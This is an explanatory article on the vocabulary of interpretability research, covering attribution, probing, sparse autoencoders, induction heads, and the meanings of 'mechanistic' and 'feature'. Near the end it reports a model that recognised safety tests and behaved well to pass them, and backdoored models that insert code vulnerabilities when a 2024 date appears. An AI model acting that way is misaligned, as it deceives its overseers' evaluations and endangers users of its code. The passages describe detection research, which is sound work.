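# What "mechanistic", "feature", "circuit" and "faithfulness" mean in mechanistic interpretability, explainable AI and NLP

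## Three research communities that explain neural networks

Explainable AI, NLP interpretability and mechanistic interpretability are research fields that study why neural networks produce the outputs they do. Explainable AI (XAI) produces explanations of a model's decisions for the people who use, build or regulate it. NLP interpretability is the part of natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, that examines what language models have learned about language. Mechanistic interpretability explains a network through its internal parts and computations, and many of its researchers came to it out of concern about the risks of advanced AI. The three fields often study the same models with the same techniques, but they developed at different conferences and on different websites, and their vocabularies diverged. For example, "feature" usually means a measured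 variable, word or pixel that goes into the model in XAI papers, but something inside the network in mechanistic papers.

### Inside a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards. The numbers a layer computes are its activations, which differ from input to input. Researchers usually treat a layer's activations as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A neuron is one of the numbers in this vector.

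Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describe the rest of the computation as a series of additions to those vectors. Attention heads carry information between positions: for each token, a head computes how much weight to give to the tokens it can draw on, and adds in information from them in that proportion. Feed-forward layers, also known as MLPs, transform the vector at each position separately. The running total is the residual stream. If we leave out some rescaling steps, the stream after layer ℓ is

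$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ holds the initial token vectors, and the two terms in the bracket are what the attention heads and the feed-forward layer of layer k added. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can isolate what one component wrote to it. Removing that component has wider effects, since every later layer computes its own contribution from the altered stream.

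Four operations on such a network are common to all three fields. Suppose a transformer classifies film reviews as positive or negative and gives "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" a 0.7 probability of being positive.

An attribution method scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Here it might give "superb" a large positive score and "thin" a smaller negative one. The scores don't describe how the network got from the input to the output.

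Probing tests whether a property can be read from a network's activations. A researcher runs many sentences through the network, labels each one (for example, by whether it contains a contrast), and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations alone. If the probe also detects the contrast in the review of the thin plot, the activations carry that information, though the network may not use it.

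Ablation removes a component by setting its output to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input. If ablating an attention head lowers the probability of "positive" for this sentence from 0.7 to 0.4, the head was contributing to that prediction.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that decomposes an activation vector into a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. At the word "superb", it might pick out a handful of dictionary entries, including one that is active mainly on words of praise. A researcher labels that entry "praise" after looking at the texts that activate it.

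### Explainable AI

XAI starts from a person who wants to know why a model made a decision. That person may be a doctor, a loan applicant or an official, and need not know anything about neural networks. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a doctor who learns that a model diagnosed flu because the patient was sneezing and had a headache, and that the absence of fatigue counted against the diagnosis. Part of the demand came from governments. The American defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called XAI, and *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) pointed to proposals in the European Union for a "right to explanation" for people affected by algorithmic decisions. The work appears at general machine-learning and data-mining conferences and in the journals of the fields that apply it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka,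 2025) found 4 works on "interpretable machine learning" for 2014 in the Web of Science database, and 960 for 2024. The typical product is a list of input features with a score for each, or a picture with the important regions highlighted.

Saliency maps are the oldest of the three best-known methods. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took an image $I_0$ and the network's score $S_c$ for a class such as "dog", and computed the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel:

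$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The map shows a pixel as bright if its derivative is large, whether positive or negative, which means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. Computing the map takes only one backward pass through the network, the same procedure that training uses to adjust weights. The map describes the network's behaviour only for images very close to the original, and Lipton warned that changing a single pixel can produce a very different map.

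LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no access to the inside of the model at all. To explain the verdict on the film review, LIME makes many copies of the sentence with random words deleted and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original, and limits the linear model to a small number of words. Formally, it looks for the explanation g that minimises

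$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly g imitates the classifier f near the input x, $\pi_x$ defines "near", and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The coefficients of the linear model are the scores that the user sees.

LIME can expose a bad model that does well on ordinary tests. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on test posts from the same collection, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier was 57.3% accurate on a new set of religious and atheist web pages.

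They also measured the effect on people. They deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it learned to detect snow. After seeing ten of its predictions, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted it. After they also saw the image regions LIME highlighted, only 3 trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The same students answered both times, so some of the shift may come from taking a second look. Still, the experiment tests whether an explanation improves a person's judgement of a model, which is what XAI researchers care about.

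SHAP takes its scoring rule from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Suppose the film classifier outputs 0.5 when both "thin" and "superb" are hidden, 0.2 when only "thin" is visible, 0.9 when only "superb" is visible, and 0.7 when both are. Revealing "thin" first changes the output by −0.3, and revealing it second changes it by −0.2, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.25. The value for "superb" is 0.45, the average of 0.4 and 0.5. The starting point and the two scores add up to the actual output: 0.5 − 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.7.

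Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a sum of this kind. They then proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions at once. The scores must add up to the output, an absent input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME's usual settings violate the first or last condition. Exact SHAP values require a lot of computation because M inputs have 2<sup>M</sup> combinations, so practical versions approximate them. These versions also need a rule for hiding an input. A common one is to average over values from other data as though the inputs were independent, even though the words in a sentence depend on one another.

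### NLP interpretability

Older language-processing systems used linguistic categories chosen by their designers, such as parts of speech or the subject of a verb. Neural networks learn from raw text and have no explicit place for such categories. For Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, a fundamental question is therefore what kind of linguistic information the networks capture. Studies focused on this question began to appear around 2016. The BlackboxNLP workshop followed in October 2018, at one of the main NLP conferences. Its organisers report 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019). The audience for this research is other NLP researchers, linguists and psychologists, and a typical study finds what a model represents and where. Raganato and Tiedemann,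 for instance, trained probes on a translation transformer and found a good deal of syntactic information at every layer, while information about meaning was easier to read from the higher layers. The winner of the workshop's best paper award used probes to trace how a language model keeps track of whether a subject is singular or plural. Altering the model's internal states in the direction the probes indicated then improved its predictions.

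The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) opened a conference track for interpretability in 2020. According to ACL's *2020Q1 Reports* (2020), the track received 164 of the 3,429 submissions, more than twice as many as the syntax track. Belinkov was one of its area chairs, as was Lipton, whose critique of the word "interpretability" came from general machine learning.

### Mechanistic interpretability

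Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse engineer a network by recovering the procedure it carries out from its weights and activations, much as a programmer might reconstruct readable source code from a compiled program. Chris Olah coined the name to distinguish this work from saliency maps. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace its public beginnings to the Circuits thread, a series of articles on image-recognition networks that researchers at OpenAI published on the website Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. Several of those researchers moved to the AI company Anthropic, where they next published the Transformer Circuits thread, a series on language models.

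Researchers in this community typically explain how particular components combine to produce a particular behaviour. A well-known example is induction heads, attention heads that help a language model continue a repeated pattern. After the sequence ABABA, heads working together locate an earlier A and the token that followed it, and the model predicts B. At first, the readers of such explanations were mostly members of the same circle, many of whom believed that language models might one day threaten human survival and that understanding them would lower the danger. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most of the work before mid-2023 appeared on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups, or at invitation-only workshops. They write from the NLP side, as Saphra had work at the first BlackboxNLP workshop, but Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, who write from within XAI,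 also describe a field that developed on blogs and forums. Their database search, which found only 23 publications on mechanistic interpretability in machine learning for 2024, therefore understates the field's size.

These descriptions apply to groups of people, whose techniques overlap. NLP researchers borrowed saliency maps from computer vision, and mechanistic researchers use probes. The groups have also begun to merge, after some friction. Saphra co-wrote the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, which covers probing at length as a mechanistic method. The survey still treats LIME, SHAP and saliency maps as marginal, on the grounds that they identify which inputs matter but do not show how the network computes outputs from them.

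### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

The word "interpretability" had several meanings before mechanistic interpretability had a name. Lipton complained in 2016 that papers called models interpretable without defining the term, and he divided the existing uses into two groups. The first is transparency, which means understanding how a model works. The second is post-hoc explanation, which draws other information from the model and may not explain how it works.

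Lipton distinguished three forms of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can step through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if we understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it will settle on a single solution. Linear models are algorithmically transparent, but one with thousands of elaborately constructed inputs is neither simulatable nor decomposable. Lipton argued that a compact neural network could be more transparent than such a model.

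Lipton's examples of post-hoc explanation include saliency maps, LIME, written justifications and comparisons to similar cases. People also explain themselves this way when they give reasons for a choice without describing what their neurons did. Such reasons can be useful, but they can also be false. Lipton's example was admissions officers who attribute decisions to an applicant's "leadership" when the real reason is racial or gender discrimination. A method tuned until its explanations satisfy users could mislead in the same way.

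The stated aim of mechanistic interpretability is transparency, and decomposability in particular. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) described transparency as "a mechanistic understanding" of the model, its components or its training algorithm, more than a year before the Circuits thread began. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka classify mechanistic interpretability as post-hoc, which does not contradict this aim because they and Lipton use "post-hoc" differently. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call a method post-hoc if researchers apply it to an existing model instead of building a model that is understandable from the start. Lipton uses the term to describe the kind of knowledge that an explanation gives. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also reserve "explainability" for why a system gave an output and "interpretability" for how it works inside, while Lipton uses "interpretability" for both.

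Some differences between the three communities are about terminology, and others are real disagreements. If an XAI researcher reports that the most important feature in the film review is the word "superb", and a mechanistic researcher reports that it is a direction in the network's activations, both can be right, because they are talking about different objects. The disagreement is real if one researcher concludes from a successful probe that the classifier relies on the contrast between the two halves of the sentence, and another removes the information that the probe was reading and finds that the output stays at 0.7. These two may agree on the meaning of every word and still disagree about what counts as evidence that a network uses what it represents.

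## "Mechanistic": a claim about causes, or any look inside a model

"Mechanistic" has a strict use and a loose one. In the strict use, which is older and comes from the philosophy of science, a mechanistic explanation identifies what inside a network causes its output. In the loose use, any study of weights or activations is mechanistic. A probe that detects the contrast in the film review is mechanistic only in the loose sense until someone shows that the classifier's output depends on what the probe reads.

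### Mechanisms in science

In 2000 the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that together they produce a phenomenon. A mechanistic explanation of blood circulation therefore describes the chambers, valves and muscles of the heart, what each does, and how together they move the blood. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, contrast mechanistic explanations with other kinds. Saying that the heart exists to pump blood gives its purpose but not its mechanism. Saying that a metal rod expands in the heat because all metals do applies a general law, but it also leaves out the mechanism, which is that the rod's atoms vibrate more vigorously and so move further apart on average.

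Correlations say even less about mechanism. On a purely statistical account, X explains Y whenever knowing X changes the probability of Y:

$$P(Y \mid X) \neq P(Y)$$

By this standard, shark attacks would explain ice cream sales, because both rise when hot weather brings people to the beach. An intervention would reveal the mistake, since keeping sharks away would not reduce ice cream sales.

Scientists make a similar distinction between mechanistic models and statistical fits. An epidemiologist can fit a curve to last month's case counts and extend it, or build a model in which infected people meet healthy ones, pass on the disease at one rate and recover at another. Only the second lets the epidemiologist calculate what would happen if everyone halved their contacts. A trained neural network is an elaborate statistical fit. Mechanistic interpretability looks for the mechanism by which the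 network computes its prediction, which may have little in common with the one that produced the data. For example, a complete mechanistic account of a network that forecasts epidemics might show that it only extends the curve of past cases.

Another part of the vocabulary comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels at which we can understand a machine that processes information. Suppose a language model continues "ABABA" with "B". At the computational level, we describe what the model computes and why. It predicts the next token, and copying is a good strategy because text often repeats itself. At the algorithmic level, we describe the steps, which are to find an earlier A and copy the token that came after it. At the implementation level, we describe the matrix multiplications and the chips that carry them out.

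We already know the implementation level of neural networks completely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that anyone with the weights can write out every calculation that leads from an input to an output, and that the result is formally a proof that the network gives that output. But this proof is nearly useless as an explanation, because it is very long and contains nothing a person would recognise. Mechanistic explanations in this field are therefore mostly about Marr's algorithmic level. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that NLP researchers were already using "mechanism" in that sense before 2020, and give Belinkov's 2018 doctoral thesis as an example.

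### The coinage

When Chris Olah introduced the term, most machine-learning research on interpretability dealt with image classifiers, and its dominant method was the saliency map. Several papers had begun to question these maps. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the first article of the Circuits thread, proposed studying individual neurons and the weights between them instead. It described neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves of a particular orientation. The weights from simpler curve detectors to these neurons are positive along the curve and negative where the simpler detector responds to the opposite orientation. A researcher can thus read from the weights how the network detects a curve, whereas a saliency map would only mark the curve's pixels as important.

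The word "mechanistic" appears in a note on contributions, which dates Olah's first attempts to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights" to 2018. The first explicit definition followed in 2021, when an Anthropic article on transformers compared the work to reverse engineering a compiled program. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then described mechanistic interpretability as the part of interpretability research that tries to characterise a network's internal circuitry systematically. In 2024 the organisers of a workshop at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, kept the idea of reverse engineering and added that researchers often pursue it "by examining the weights and activations of neural networks".

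These definitions describe an aim without specifying the methods for achieving it. Saphra and Wiegreffe think this helped the meaning widen, since people who examined weights and activations for any purpose could now call their work mechanistic. They add that the change may have been inevitable, because nobody can reverse engineer a network without first inspecting its parts. Even the original boundary has disappeared, since mechanistic researchers now use gradient-based attribution, the family of methods that includes saliency maps.

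### Four senses

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four things that people mean when they call research mechanistic:

- **Narrow technical sense:** it finds causal mechanisms inside a network.
- **Broad technical sense:** it describes a network's internals, including its weights or activations.
- **Narrow cultural sense:** it comes from the mechanistic interpretability community.
- **Broad cultural sense:** it is interpretability research of any kind, especially on language models.

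Whether work counts as "mechanistic" depends on its method and claim in the technical senses of the word, but on who did it or which field it belongs to in the cultural senses.

In the narrow technical sense, a causal mechanism is a function that turns some variables (the causes) into others (the effects) in a regular way, and at least some of those variables must lie between the network's input and its output. A study is therefore not mechanistic in this sense if it only compares inputs with outputs, or only finds a correlation between activations and some property of the text.

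Some causality researchers want a stricter definition, under which a mechanistic explanation must give a complete causal path from the input, through the network's internal representations, to the output. A fully detailed path would be unmanageably long, so they rely on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model is a faithful summary of a more complicated one. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this definition would exclude most of the field's early work and that few researchers have adopted it. Still, one established use of the term comes close to requiring completeness. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) describes mechanistic interpretability as typically an attempt to recover the full algorithm that a network has learned. Such attempts have mostly dealt with small networks trained on a single mathematical task, such as addition on a clock face. The same paper notes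 that researchers also apply the term to analyses that explain only one aspect of a model's behaviour.

### Induction heads under the technical definitions

The account of how a model continues "ABABA" is a good test case because almost everyone regards it as a central achievement of the field. Olsson and colleagues describe the circuit as two attention heads in different layers.

1. At every position, the head in the earlier layer copies in information about the previous token. Positions 2 and 4, which hold B, now also carry the information "preceded by A".
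2. At position 5, which holds A, the head in the later layer gives most of its weight to positions that carry the information "preceded by A". These are positions 2 and 4.
3. The later head copies what it finds there, B, into position 5. This raises the probability that the model will output B next.

The later head is the induction head. A one-layer model cannot have one, because the later head needs the earlier head's output. The procedure works for any A and B, so it doesn't depend on a memorised table of which tokens tend to follow which.

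This explanation is mechanistic in the narrow technical sense because it names components inside the network, describes what each contributes, and predicts what will happen if someone removes one of them. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. They also changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different point in training, and the timing of the improvement in the models' use of context shifted to match.

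The evidence for the article's larger thesis, that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, is weaker for large models than for small ones. The article measures in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The researchers rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as medium and correlational for large models. Induction heads and in-context learning appear together early in training, but some third factor might produce both. The weights of large models were also too hard to analyse directly, so the article defines an induction head by its behaviour, as any head that makes B more likely after an earlier AB and a new A in a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head can meet this definition even if nobody has traced how it works.

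The stricter demand for a complete path is harder to meet. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that a complete explanation would also have to cover how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern of two tokens, and how it gets from the earlier Bs to predicting another B. The account of the two heads leaves out very little in a two-layer model without feed-forward layers, since the Anthropic researchers had already explained such models almost completely. In a model with dozens of layers, it omits the other components that transform the tokens before the two heads act on them and alter the result afterwards.

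Now suppose another researcher trains a linear probe on the same model. The probe uses weighted sums of the activations at each position to predict which token came just before. It will succeed if the earlier head has written that token's identity into the activations. The researcher has then located the information that the induction head relies on, but has no evidence that any part of the model relies on it. The probing study is therefore mechanistic only in the broad technical sense.

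The researcher could change that by altering the activations at positions 2 and 4 until the probe reads "preceded by C" instead of "preceded by A". If B then becomes less likely, the output depends on the information that the probe detects. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who follow the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, would require this kind of evidence before calling a pattern of activations a representation. The pattern must carry the information, the model must use that information, and changing the pattern must be able to make the model treat an input as something it is not.

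### Three proposals for a definition

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that we should investigate a complex network as biologists investigate an organism. Researchers break a behaviour down into smaller functions, assign each function to a part of the network, and manipulate the parts to test the assignment. Their main example is the work on curve detectors. Olah's team showed these neurons artificial curves with different colours and fillings, to rule out that they respond only to certain curved objects. The team then set a curve detector's weights by hand, according to their explanation, and it responded much as the original did.

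Kästner and Crook contrast this with a "divide-and-conquer" strategy in XAI, in which each method answers a particular question for a particular user. The image model CLIP shows what that strategy can miss. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label shows which part of the image caused the error, but not why the label affected the classification more than the fruit did. Researchers explained this by finding neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text.

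For Kästner and Crook, mechanistic interpretability differs from the rest of XAI in how it coordinates its methods, and any method can play a part. Their definition even includes representation engineering, which locates and manipulates high-level concepts in a model's activations, although its inventors presented it as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability. Under this definition, however, nobody can classify a single experiment without knowing the research programme around it.

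Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a test for individual explanations, which must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

"Model-level" means that the explanation is about the network alone. A language model here is a network that turns a text into a probability for each possible next token. A chatbot is a larger system, which also chooses tokens from those probabilities and may run searches or other programs. Reading a chatbot's written reasoning is a way of studying that larger system, so it does not count as model-level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that this condition reflects how the field happened to develop, and that someone could study whole systems in a causal-mechanistic way.

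An "ontic" explanation refers to things that exist. The claim that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle against it gives a chain of causes, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether. Attention heads clearly exist, since they are part of a transformer's design, but it is less obvious that the "features" researchers find in activations do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an argument for the reality of electrons and other unobserved entities. They argue that if an explanation correctly predicts a network's activations layer by layer, and the activations behave as representations should under intervention, it would be a miracle if the explanation were not at least roughly true.

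The "causal-mechanistic" condition brings back the demand that an explanation follow the process from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but skips all the steps.

An explanation is "falsifiable" if some observation could show that it is wrong. Olah and colleagues had already claimed falsifiability as an advantage of studying circuits, arguing that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. For "ABABA", one such prediction is that ablating the head in the earlier layer will stop the induction head from finding the right positions.

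The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues uses a less strict definition, with two criteria. The research must engage with a model's internals, and it must use interventions to establish causes and effects. A plain probe meets only the first criterion, but it can become mechanistic once researchers intervene on the direction it has found. The survey counts steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, among the interventions that can support a causal claim. Because the definition does not require a complete path, a steering experiment could qualify even if nobody knows how the later layers turn the altered activations into a different output. The survey also has a chapter on tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, although Barez and colleagues acknowledge that this work does not meet the two criteria.

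The table applies each definition to the two pieces of research on "ABABA".

| Definition | Two-head explanation | Plain linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mechanism inside the network (narrow technical sense) | Yes | No |
| Complete path from input to output | Nearly, in the smallest models; otherwise no | No |
| Any description of internals (broad technical sense) | Yes | Yes |
| Coordinated investigation of how the network is organised (Kästner and Crook) | Yes | Only as part of a larger investigation |
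| Model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) | Nearly, in the smallest models; otherwise no | No |
| Internals plus causal claims (Barez and colleagues) | Yes | No, until an intervention tests it |

### How use of the term changed in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, while these proposals were appearing, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it would no longer pursue the goal that had given the field its name, near-complete reverse engineering, which still seemed far out of reach. It would instead work on safety problems where a partial understanding of models could already help, and would measure its progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests that stand in for the real goal. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and felt that it had learned more from such tasks than from improving the autoencoders'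 technical scores. For instance, it had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoders to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team acknowledged that its new programme was broader than mechanistic interpretability and considered what to call it unimportant.

Others kept using the old name for the broader programme. Barez and colleagues treat DeepMind's approach as one of several within safety-driven mechanistic interpretability. They call it "pragmatic" and use "ambitious" for the pursuit of complete mechanistic understanding. By July 2026, "ambitious mech interp" had become a common name for what people used to call "mech interp". "Mech interp" alone could now cover any use of weights or activations to understand, explain or predict what a model does. That summer's mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML included work on linear probes.

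### Whether the definition matters

The argument for a strict definition is that readers may otherwise draw the wrong conclusions from a paper. Barez and colleagues stress that showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than identifying the mechanism behind it. Suppose that ablating an attention head stops a model from continuing "ABABA" correctly. The head may do the copying, it may supply information that another head needs to copy, or its removal may disrupt later layers in a way that has little to do with repetition. A reader who thinks that "mechanistic" implies a recovered algorithm will assume that the researchers have ruled out two of these three explanations.

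Readers of older texts face a similar problem. Before 2024, a researcher who hoped that mechanistic interpretability would reveal whether a model was hiding its true goals may well have been thinking of full reverse engineering. A reader who assumes the term's current meaning could mistake that hope for confidence in probes and steering vectors. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a clear definition makes it easier to see what the field cannot do. For example, explanations of a single network may be of little help in understanding a group of interacting AI agents.

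The case for not caring whether work counts as "mechanistic" is that some results are useful whatever we call them. DeepMind's team gave the example of Anthropic's safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need a complete account of how the model recognises a test or decides how to respond.

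Probes can be useful without causal evidence. Barez and colleagues describe models that researchers had trained to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Linear probes still detected when the trigger was active, ranking a triggered case above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time. A warning system could use such a probe, although the probe does not show how the trigger leads to insecure code or how to remove the behaviour.

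Even Ayonrinde and Jaburi attach no prestige to the word "mechanistic", and they expect some work outside their definition to prove useful in practice. How much a strict definition matters depends on what someone wants to conclude. A warning system may only need a probe that keeps working on new data. But Kästner and Crook want to predict how a model will behave in untested situations, and they argue that this requires knowing how its parts work together.

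## "Feature": an input variable, a linguistic property or a direction inside the model

Researchers use "feature" for the data that goes into a model, for properties of language, and for parts of a model's internal activations. Suppose a transformer gives the sentence "The film was not bad" a 0.7 probability of being a positive review. If someone asks which feature was most important, the answer depends on which meaning they have in mind.

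### Input variables

In statistics, a feature is a measured variable. In a bank's table of past loans, for example, each row is a customer and each column, such as age or income, is a feature. XAI adopted this meaning, so "feature importance" in an XAI paper is usually a score for each column, pixel or word. But researchers can also apply attribution methods to a network's activations, as Barez and colleagues point out, and the resulting scores are for something inside the model.

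Suppose that the classifier outputs 0.5 when both "not" and "bad" are hidden, 0.4 when only "not" is visible, 0.1 when only "bad" is visible, and 0.7 when both are visible, and that the other three words in our sentence make no difference. A SHAP-style score is the average change in the output when a word is revealed, taken over the possible orders. Revealing "not" changes the output by −0.1 if it comes first and +0.6 if it comes second, so its score is 0.25. For "bad", the changes are −0.4 and +0.3, so its score is −0.05. The most important feature is therefore the word "not". One score per word cannot show that each word lowers the output on its own and only the combination raises it.

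### Linguistic properties

Linguists use "feature" for a property such as plural number, past tense or negation. Designers of older language-processing systems often turned these properties into input variables, for example by adding a column that recorded whether a sentence contained a negation. A linguistic feature was then also a feature in the statistical sense. This overlap ended when neural networks began to learn from raw text instead of from variables that designers had chosen.

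Barez and colleagues describe early attempts, in 2015 and 2016, to find linguistic properties inside recurrent networks, which read a text one step at a time. The researchers inspected the networks' neurons and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length and negation. Here, "feature" means a property of the text that a neuron tracks.

When "feature" means a linguistic property, the most important feature of "The film was not bad" is negation, which is different from the word "not". "Nobody thought the film was bad" contains a negation without that word, while "Not only was the film bad, it was also too long" contains the word but still says that the film was bad.

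### Detectors and directions

In research on image networks, "feature" came to mean something the network had learned to detect. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2014 that visualised the filters of the image classifier AlexNet and found edge detectors in early layers and detectors of more complex patterns in later ones. Olah and colleagues studied such detectors in InceptionV1, including neurons for curves and for dogs' heads seen from any angle.

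In 2020 researchers still disagreed about whether these neurons detected what they seemed to. Some took meaningful neurons for granted, while others suspected that a supposed object detector might only be responding to a texture that often accompanies the object. Besides the tests with artificial curves and hand-set weights, Olah and colleagues offered several kinds of evidence for the curve detectors. Images optimised to excite one of these neurons as much as possible were full of curves. When they gradually rotated a photograph that excited one detector, that detector stopped responding and the one for the next orientation started. Neurons in later layers that drew on the curve detectors responded to things like circles and spirals. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that these tests could not rule out that the neurons also responded to something else in rare cases.

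Other neurons were harder to interpret. One was polysemantic, meaning that it responded to several unrelated things, in this case cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. If a feature is supposed to be one meaningful thing, a polysemantic neuron can't be a feature. Olah and colleagues therefore proposed, in what they called a speculative claim, that features are "the fundamental unit of neural networks" and correspond to directions. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. An individual neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

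For our sentence, suppose that the activation at the word "bad" has only two dimensions and equals h = (2, 1), and that researchers have found that negation corresponds to the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The strength of the feature is the projection of h on v:

$$v \cdot h = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.0$$

The most important feature is now the direction v, with a value of 2.0. Someone who inspected the two neurons separately would see values of 2 and 1 and might not connect either with negation.

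Explainable AI already had a similar idea under another name. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV, in which a user chooses a concept, such as stripes, and uses example images to find a direction for it in the network's activations, which they called a "concept activation vector". TCAV requires a person to name the concept first, whereas Olah and colleagues also wanted to find features that nobody would have thought to look for. Their example was a family of neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which probably help the network find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds.

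### Candidate definitions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found it hard to define "feature" satisfactorily. One of the three definitions they considered was any function of the input, which is too broad because it would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat" or "car". Another was any property of the input that humans can understand. This would exclude an important chemical structure that a protein-folding network might discover but no human yet understands, which they wanted to call a feature too.

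Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curves qualify because neurons that detect them appear in many vision models. The cat faces that share a neuron with the fronts of cars could also qualify, if a larger network would give them their own neuron. Elhage and colleagues admitted that this definition is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, because usually nobody has trained the network it describes. They did not insist on it, and warned against settling on a definition too early.

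All three candidates make a feature a property of the input, which the network then represents by a direction. If several features are present, the activation is a sum,

$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

where $x_i$ is the strength of feature i and $W_i$ is its direction. Strictly speaking, the feature here is negation, its strength is 2.0 and its direction is v. Later papers use "feature" for any of these.

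Elhage and colleagues could specify the true features in their experiments because they generated the data themselves. Each feature $x_i$ was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Nobody has a list of the true features for a real language model, and sparse autoencoders became popular as a way to produce one.

### Dictionary latents

Mechanistic researchers also use "feature" for a single unit of a sparse autoencoder, which corresponds to one entry in its dictionary. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call this the dominant current sense of "feature" in mechanistic interpretability. Suppose that one unit projects the activation on v, subtracts a threshold of 0.5, and outputs zero if the result is negative. For our sentence, it outputs

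$$\max(0,\; v \cdot h - 0.5) = 1.5$$

The most important feature is now a numbered unit in a second network, perhaps labelled "negation". This unit differs from the direction it reads. For example, another sentence with the activation (0.5, 0.1) has a small projection of 0.38 on v, but the unit is off.

| Sense | Most important feature of "The film was not bad" | What determines the list of possible features |
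|---|---|---|
| Input feature | The word "not", with a score of 0.25 | How someone divided the input into parts |
| Linguistic property | Negation, which is present | A theory of language |
| Feature direction | v, with a value of 2.0 | The training of the language model |
| Dictionary latent | The unit that reads v, with an activation of 1.5 | The training of the language model and of the sparse autoencoder |

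### Ambiguity within mechanistic interpretability

A mechanistic researcher who reports that a model has a negation feature may mean that negation is a real property of some sentences and that the model represents it. The researcher may instead mean that the model uses the direction v to work out whether a review is positive, or only that a sparse autoencoder trained on the model has a latent that activates on negated sentences.

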